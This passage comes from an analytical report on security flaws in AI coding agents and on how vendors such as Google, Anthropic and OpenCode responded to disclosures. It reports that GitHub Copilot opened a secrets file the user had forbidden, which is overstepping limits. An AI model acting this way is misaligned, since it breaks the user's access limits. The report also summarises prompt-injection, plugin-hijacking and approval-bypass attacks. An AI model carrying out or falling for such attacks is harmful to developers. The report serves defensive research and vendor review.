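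AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes millions of agents as affected, but an attacker could reach only those with a plugin whose repository the attacker controlled. For every agent except Gemini CLI, the attack also depended on where the plugin's author hosted the code, and GitHub's own platform blocked it. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says that customers who used them were safe. Anthropic and OpenAI both released fixes, which supports AIR's core finding.

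AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. According to Constantin, the first safe versions are Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by the time AIR published. ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub said its platform prevents the attack, and that the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. Google was retiring Gemini CLI and did not plan to fix it, and advised users to move to Antigravity, which does not use the pinning system that the attack defeats.

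To fix the flaw, the agent only has to compare the downloaded code with the recorded identifier and stop if they differ. A marketplace cannot fully replace this check because the agent resolves the identifier on the user's machine. GhostApproval involved a similar mistake, in which the software relied on a file's name without checking where it led. Gemini CLI was almost eleven months old when AIR found the plugin flaw, and four development teams had made the same error, so neither one product's age nor one programmer's carelessness explains it.

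### What larger samples of user reports add

Researchers' disclosures are few and carefully chosen. Two studies instead collected large numbers of problems that users had reported themselves.

Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, collected bug reports from the public GitHub pages of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They kept reports that the projects had closed by December 12, 2025, removed duplicates and reports of user error, and read the remaining 3,864 by hand. Of these, 66 (1.7%) were security bugs, and about two thirds were functional failures, such as the tool not applying an edit.

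The location of the bugs is more informative than the small number classed as security bugs. The researchers place 37.6% of the bugs in the part that calls tools and 25% in the part that runs commands. Many of the safeguards that researchers have defeated operate in these two parts. Although a failed edit is not a security flaw, frequent ordinary mistakes there make it more plausible that some approval and path checks are also faulty.

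The 1.7% figure is a poor measure of how many security flaws the products had. Coordinated disclosure keeps many serious flaws off the public bug lists, and users don't report attacks they did not notice. The study also covers only closed reports, which leaves out problems that nobody had dealt with. The counts cannot be used to rank the products, because the final sample contains only 329 of 7,988 reports for Gemini CLI but 1,192 of 3,883 for Codex.

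In *Impossible to hide secret*, Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit posts from January 2023 to March 2026. A language model filtered the posts, and two researchers reviewed the 3,801 it selected and kept 446 about security or privacy. To test the filter, the team read 200 posts it had rejected and found none relevant.

Most of the problems came from product design, such as how much data the agent could read or what it could do unchecked, rather than from the underlying model. In one post, GitHub Copilot opened a file of secrets that the user had forbidden it to access. When the researchers tried the same thing, Copilot ignored the restriction after two rounds of debugging. These posts show safeguards failing in everyday work, whereas private disclosures tend to describe attacks.

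The number of posts peaked in mid-2025, then declined and stayed fairly stable. This could mean that the tools improved after an immature period. But Gemini CLI and Kiro both launched that summer, so developers may have had more new products to discuss. They may also have stopped posting about problems that everyone already knew about. The counts combine many products of different ages, so they cannot show how any one product's security changes as it gets older.

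### Immaturity or design?

One explanation for the early flaws is that the products were immature. A company releases a product quickly with a limited number of mistakes, outsiders find them, and patches gradually remove them. The Gemini CLI fix fits this explanation, since Tracebit's attack no longer ran unnoticed on the new version. Most of the other fixes also fit, since they stopped particular attacks within weeks or months.

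The other explanation is that the design keeps producing flaws. An agent is useful because it turns material from many sources into actions, and each new feature adds a source or a kind of action. Plugins, built-in browsers, preview panes and automated workflows have all created openings for attackers, and patching one does not fix the others. Marzouk's IDEsaster study of more than ten products found that older editor features can create openings too.

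Some evidence fits both explanations. Cortex Code came out six months after Tracebit published the Gemini CLI flaw, and its approval check had a closely related flaw that left some commands it was about to run unaccounted for. Each product may have been immature in the same way, but the task also seems to make this error easy, because it is hard to tell from a command line's text what it will do. The continuing flaws of 2026, especially Kiro's return to nearly the same weakness, favor the design explanation overall. They do not prove it, because nobody has measured how much testing each product received.

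The most useful missing number is how much testing it took to find each flaw. Suppose researchers spend 100 hours testing a product in its first month and find 12 flaws, then spend 25 hours a year later and find three. The count has fallen by three quarters, but the rate is 0.12 flaws per hour both times. Bug bounty programs could supply part of this data by publishing how many reports they receive and reject.

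It would also help to know when each flaw entered the code. If immaturity is the main cause, most flaws should date from the first versions, and researchers should find fewer per hour as the product ages. If the design is the main cause, flaws should cluster around new features, even in old products. Vendors' notices often leave unclear when a flaw was introduced. AWS, for example, lists the versions of Kiro before each fix as affected, without stating which one introduced the problem. Pillar's report on OpenCode, by contrast, names both the first and the last vulnerable version. Zhang and colleagues published their data, including the date of every bug report, so someone could compare the 66 security bugs with each product's age and release history, though 66 is a small number to split among three products.

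Researchers could also test this directly by taking every major coding tool launched in a given year, including those without reported flaws, and running one fixed set of attacks against each archived version. They would need to repeat each attack many times, because model responses vary, and use the same model throughout, because a more resistant model could hide a faulty check that the vendor had not fixed. Such a test would remove the effect of publicity. However, it would find only known kinds of flaws, so a steady decline in successful attacks could mean that vendors had blocked those particular attacks while new features introduced other flaws.

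## What do vendors' reasons and responses show about their security review?

Vendors rarely publish their internal security reviews, so outsiders do not know how Google tested Gemini CLI or Antigravity before release. The tests vendors do describe mostly concern the model. Anthropic measured how often Auto mode's classifier missed a dangerous action, and paid an outside company to test how well its models resist injected text. But the flaws Tracebit and Mindgard found were largely in the program around the model, where an allowlist check misread a command and a file-access setting had no effect. Google's replies to Tracebit and Mindgard describe protections and reward rules but no tests before release.

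The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from vendors' reasons for unsafe defaults and how they handled the reports they received. A flaw found within a day of launch does not prove that the vendor skipped security review. Suppose a product starts with ten serious flaws and reviewers have an 80% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of catching all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so even this careful review would miss at least one flaw in nearly nine out of ten such products. Which flaws the reviewers missed is more informative, because they have little excuse for missing one that somebody has already published, or a setting that does nothing.

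### Flaws that came with the code

Google paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive license to Windsurf's code, according to Embrace The Red. Rehberger had reported his findings to Windsurf in May 2025, before the deal, and discussed them publicly that August in a series called the Month of AI Bugs. When Antigravity came out in November, he found that Google had not addressed the findings.

In *The Space Race*, Magid and Kupchik (2026) of Lumia Security report further signs of the shared origin. Antigravity's editor, like Windsurf's, hands the agent's work to a separate program called a language server. Names inside Antigravity's language server still refer to Cascade, Windsurf's agent.

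The license explains how Antigravity got the flaws, but not why Google hadn't fixed them. Rehberger considered the fixes relatively simple. Windsurf's makers may never have passed his reports to Google, since a code license need not include a list of open security problems. But his write-ups had been public for about three months, and a reviewer who searched for known flaws in Windsurf should have found them.

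The license and the reused code do not explain every flaw. Antigravity's response to invisible characters came from Google's own models, and Cursor changed a default for the worse when it decided to ship with Workspace Trust switched off.

### Convenience and haste

Anysphere defended that choice by citing usability. Google told Tracebit that Gemini CLI offered sandboxes and displayed a red warning to anyone without one, which also suggests a trade-off. The answer is evidence in Google's favor, because someone had to anticipate hostile commands to build the sandbox support and the warning. Google left sandboxing optional without explaining why, but sandboxes can block software builds and tests, and a container needs extra software.

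A usability defense is stronger when the safer design would have inconvenienced users, as a default sandbox or a prompt before every terminal command would. Comparing the whole command with the allowlist would have given Gemini CLI's users an extra prompt only when a command contained something they had not approved. Making Antigravity's file-access setting work would not have inconvenienced people who had left access outside the project disabled. Usability can therefore explain the missing sandbox and the Auto setting for terminal commands, but not the errors that Tracebit and Mindgard found.

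*Bad Vibes* (Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, 2026), a Black Hat Asia presentation by two Palo Alto Networks researchers, found that some vendors, mostly larger ones, try to provide both security and autonomy, while others leave users to choose between the two.

Haste is harder to establish from outside. Rehberger suggested, only as a guess, that Antigravity's release had caught Google's security team somewhat off guard. Magid and Kupchik blame fast development cycles in general, but one of their findings is more specific. On macOS, Antigravity let other devices on the network open a web page that contained the user's login token for the AI service. The researchers think Google exposed the page by mistake, because its submit button did not work from another device. On Windows, the page was missing only because a faulty file path kept it from starting. The page looks like a component that nobody had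 tested as part of the finished product.

Google launched Antigravity alongside its new Gemini 3 Pro model, and the model's release may have determined the launch date. No public source shows that Google shortened a security review to meet that date.

OpenCode, a much smaller vendor, was the only one to openly blame its own growth. In late 2025, researchers reported that it ran a local server without a password, through which a website could run commands on the developer's machine. They contacted the project repeatedly and received no answer. They had written to an unmonitored email address from a different project because OpenCode's main project had no proper security contact file. In January 2026, the maintainer who posts as thdxr wrote on Hacker News that usage had grown rapidly, that the team was "overwhelmed with issues" and that it had handled security reports badly. Once the team learned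 of the flaw, it fixed it by turning the server off by default, and according to another participant in the discussion it also added a password. At the time, thdxr was still seeking advice, funding for a bug bounty and outside audits. This admission shows that a popular coding agent could reach many developers before anyone had organized its security work. The same conclusion cannot be extended to Google, which has run a bug bounty for years.

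### What the threat model leaves out

Marzouk attributes the IDEsaster flaws to vendors examining the agent and forgetting the editor beneath it, an explanation that covers more cases than licensed code does. ReversingLabs, a software security company, collected industry reactions to it. David Brumley of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd said programmers wrote developer tools assuming that only humans would use them. Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, added that ordinary vulnerability scanning might miss these attacks because each feature works as intended. A security review that relied on such scanning could therefore find nothing wrong.

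Some gaps in a threat model are deliberate, however. Vendors often reply that they considered a case and chose not to defend against it. Google dismissed a report by Magid and Kupchik about stealing login tokens from Antigravity's memory because its policy excludes attacks that begin on the user's own machine. The researchers consider the exclusion too broad, since malware that acts through Antigravity could make its activity look like the editor's.

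Anthropic similarly limits what the trust prompt covers. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* concerns a malicious pull request to a project the developer has already trusted. Anthropic replied that new content does not bring back the prompt, and that the prompt is not meant to protect people from malicious changes to a trusted project. This is consistent with its position that trust covers the whole project. But a developer who reviews a stranger's pull request has decided to trust only the project's owners.

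The Model Context Protocol raises the same issue on a larger scale. It lets a program start a local MCP server by running a command, so if the program lets an outsider influence that command, the outsider can run code. According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, this design led to more than ten CVEs rated high or critical, and the company ran commands on six live platforms to demonstrate the risk. Anthropic, which created the protocol, answered that the behavior is by design and a secure default, and that each developer has to check the input.

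This argument has some merit, since any function that starts programs will start a harmful one if a developer passes it the wrong text. But OX Security, which sells a product that detects such configurations, counts more than 200 affected open-source projects. When that many teams make the same mistake, changing the shared component, as databases did by adding prepared statements, is probably more effective than reminding each team to be careful.

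### How vendors handled the reports

Google received Tracebit's report on Gemini CLI on June 27, 2025, and rated it priority 2 and severity 4 the same day, on scales where lower numbers are more urgent. Twenty-six days later, on July 23, Google raised it to priority 1 and severity 1 and escalated it to the product team. Google released the fix two days later. That short interval suggests that assessment delayed the fix more than engineering did, although developers may have started work before the escalation.

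Nobody has explained why the rating changed. Other people also found the command-matching flaw that month, which may have drawn attention to it. The first assessor may also have taken the report for just another case of prompt injection. Tracebit anticipated that reaction and argued in its post that the danger came from the combination of injected text, weak validation and a misleading display. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman met similar doubts from some of the people they dealt with, who did not agree that running code through prompt injection is a severe issue.

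Mindgard sent Google its report on Antigravity on November 19. Two days later, Google closed it as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", but the accompanying message said that Google already knew about the issue. These are different reasons, since a known issue is a problem awaiting a fix and intended behavior is not. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day.

The message referred to a page of known issues, but under that page's terms Mindgard's report should have stayed open. Google listed code execution there as a known issue when the terminal setting was on Auto or Turbo, and asked researchers to file a report if the setting was off, as it was in Mindgard's test. The person who closed the report had evidently matched it to a general category without comparing the details. On November 25, after Mindgard published, Google asked which review setting the company had used and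 passed the report to the product team. It also indicated that the flaw did not seem severe enough for a reward, though a panel had yet to decide.

Anthropic's responses to two reports on its desktop software are the hardest to reconcile. On July 23, 2026, Forever Security reported that a local file opened in Claude Desktop's browser could read the rest of the disk. Anthropic declined the report because the user had trusted the project. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic accepted a report that Noma Security filed the next day as valid. Noma's SneakPeek attack also used a project file to read private files.

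Forever's attack required the developer to click a link, whereas Noma's only required the developer to ask the agent to review a report. But that difference is irrelevant to the principle that trust covers the project's contents, and both attacks got past a limit that Anthropic had built. If that principle determines whether a report is valid, both reports should have had the same outcome. By October 29, Anthropic had fixed the problem that Forever reported. Microsoft also declined Forever's report on VS Code, citing the trust prompt. Gal Weizman of Forever objects that the prompt protects nobody, because declining it makes the tool unusable and so everyone accepts.

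Forever's tests showed no consistent link between replying to a report and fixing the flaw quickly. Cursor never replied but released a fix in three weeks. GitHub fixed its flaw before Forever had filed a report. By late October, OpenAI had not answered a report that Forever sent on July 27.

| Report | First response | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tracebit on Gemini CLI, June 2025 | Low severity | Upgraded after 26 days, fixed two days later |
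| Mindgard on Antigravity, November 2025 | Closed as intended behavior | Reopened, no confirmed fix |
| Magid and Kupchik on Antigravity's exposed page | Accepted | Fixed in January 2026, bounty paid |
| Pillar Security on Antigravity's file search, January 2026 | Accepted | Fixed in February, bounty paid |
| Forever Security on Claude Desktop, July 2026 | Declined | Fixed by October |
| Noma Security on Claude Code Desktop, July 2026 | Accepted | Fixed, after researchers got around a first patch |

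Google handled later Antigravity reports better than Mindgard's. Both Pillar and Mindgard had run code under strict settings, so the subject of the reports alone does not explain the difference. Google may have improved its process after the November publicity, but four reports on two products are too few to establish a trend.

Assessors also have to sort through many worthless reports. A participant in the thdxr discussion who had helped to run a bug bounty recalled that 95% of submissions amounted to nothing. At that rate, 100 reports contain five genuine ones. An assessor who passes on every genuine report and correctly rejects 95% of the others still sends the engineers about five false alarms, so about half the reports that reach them are worthless. Companies therefore have reason to close doubtful reports quickly, but they risk closing genuine ones, as Google did with Mindgard's. Google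 limited the damage by reopening that report within the day.

### What a known-issues page proves

A published known issue shows that the company was aware of a risk, but not that it skipped a security review. A review may have found the problem and a manager may have decided to ship anyway. Antigravity's known-issues page does not prove that Google knew about the problems at release, because according to Embrace The Red, Google began documenting them publicly only after researchers had started to report them on launch day.

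The trust dialog that Mindgard saw within days of launch is better evidence of early awareness, because it already warned of data theft. Google therefore understood the general danger, though not necessarily the specific flaws. PromptArmor summarizes Google's approach as a disclaimer about existing risks.

Google was also frank on its known-issues page, writing that the agent was cautious about opening sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement". Yet according to Mindgard, Google told users in its documentation that the agent could reach only the project and the application's own folder, and the product offered a setting to keep it out of everything else. Developers who relied on the documentation had good reason to believe in a limit that Google described elsewhere as unenforced. This contradiction is stronger evidence of poor review than the number of flaws, because finding it required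 only comparing two of Google's own pages with the product, not an attack.

On November 25, Google widened the entry on data theft. The entry had mentioned only leaks through the display of formatted text, but now covered "multiple vectors", including tool calls, and leaks "by other means". Google did not announce the change or tell Mindgard, which accused the company of quietly reframing real vulnerabilities. However, Google may have been updating the page as reports came in. Rehberger had reported a leak through a tool that fetches web pages, and the new wording fits his finding much better than Mindgard's, which concerned a planted file. A dated list of changes would have removed the suspicion.

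The wording of known-issue entries affected researchers' rewards because, as Willison notes, known issues did not qualify for them. Companies need a rule like this to avoid paying repeatedly for the same flaw, but it gives them an incentive to describe known issues broadly. It also weakens researchers' incentive to look for a worse version of a listed issue. Entries that state precisely which settings and consequences they cover would reduce both problems. Google's entry on code execution came close to doing this, but an assessor misapplied it.

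### Fixes without an advisory

In September 2026, OpenCode's developer published no advisory or CVE when it fixed the critical flaw that Pillar Security had reported. Eight months earlier, the maintainer, thdxr, had promised to do better and had written about learning how the CVE process worked, so inexperience was a weaker excuse by September. Large companies also omit CVEs. Google assigned none when it fixed Antigravity's exposed web page, although it paid Magid and Kupchik a bounty.

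Ashkenazi and Tsukerman provide the best measure of how common this is. They reported 81 flaws in coding agents before they stopped counting, and received 18 CVEs, some not yet public. Most of the large vendors fixed the flaws quickly but were slow to assign CVEs. The table totals the researchers' figures for six products.

| Product | Reports | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 13 | 3 |
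| Codex | 10 | 0 |
| Kiro | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 5 | 0 |

These numbers show that a short list of CVEs is not evidence that a product is safe. A company that compared Codex with Cursor by counting CVEs would conclude that Codex had no flaws, although the two researchers reported ten. The numbers cannot be used to rank the products' security, because the researchers did not search each product equally and vendors may have rejected some reports.

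Users still need notice of a security fix, even if a vendor argues that many of these tools update themselves. An automatic update protects users from future attacks, but without a notice, someone whose tokens an attacker stole before the update has no reason to replace them. Companies that hold software at a fixed version also need to know when an update is urgent.

### Checks for a review of agent features

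Marzouk proposes a "Secure for AI" principle, which ReversingLabs describes as an extension of "Secure by Design", the older idea that makers should build in security from the start. Under Marzouk's principle, designers should explicitly consider how existing and planned AI components could use or misuse each part of a system. Brumley would apply this to every feature in the editor by imagining a malicious AI acting on the developer's behalf. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks vendors have instead followed an old pattern of building the capability first and adding security later.

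The cases suggest more specific checks for a vendor about to release an agent:

1. Repeat the attacks from every earlier report, including reports on products whose code the new one reuses. This would have exposed the Windsurf flaws in Antigravity.
2. List every way the agent can change a file or start a program, and confirm that each passes through the same check. Antigravity failed this test twice, with Mindgard's file edit and Pillar's file search.
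3. For each file the agent can change, find out which programs read it and what they do with it.
4. Try to break each restrictive setting, using every tool the agent has.
5. Compare what an approval prompt displays with what will happen afterward. The Gemini CLI and GhostApproval flaws both involved a mismatch.
6. Replace the model with a test program that always obeys the attacker, and see what the remaining safeguards stop.

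The last check removes the randomness of a model's answers, so a pass or a failure means the same thing each time. It also keeps a model's caution from masking a faulty safeguard, a problem that could reappear when a user switched to another model. Most of the checks need only ordinary testing, but the third is the hardest to complete because users install extensions the vendor has never seen. A vendor could pass all six and still miss a new kind of attack.

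These failures occurred at several companies. Fortune (2025) names Amazon, Cursor, GitHub and Google among those whose coding tools had critical prompt injection vulnerabilities that year. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the six checks each company already performed.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, including software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, Article 14 has required a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. The first two deadlines apply to severe security incidents as well. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

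The duty covers a flaw only if someone has exploited it, so it would not have applied to the launch-week flaws in Gemini CLI and Antigravity, for which there is no public evidence of attacks. It would not require an advisory for OpenCode's September fix either, unless someone had exploited the flaw. The tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace is more likely to be covered, because an incident counts as severe if it can introduce malicious code into users' systems. Manufacturers report to the authorities, so the public may never learn whether they met a deadline.

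The Act's broader requirements, due to apply from December 11, 2027, are more relevant to these products. Manufacturers will have to supply products with no known exploitable vulnerabilities and with a secure default configuration. They will also have to provide a contact address for vulnerability reports, which would have helped reports reach OpenCode's team sooner, and publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is largely exempt, but OpenCode had begun selling subscriptions by January 2026, so it may well be covered.

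It is uncertain how regulators will apply these rules to agents. The requirements depend on each manufacturer's own risk assessment, and a vendor could argue that no one can remove prompt injection entirely. A published list of unfixed routes for data theft would still be awkward to defend. Manufacturers will also have to document their risk assessment and give it to the authorities on request, so regulators, though not researchers or customers, could see what a vendor considered before release.
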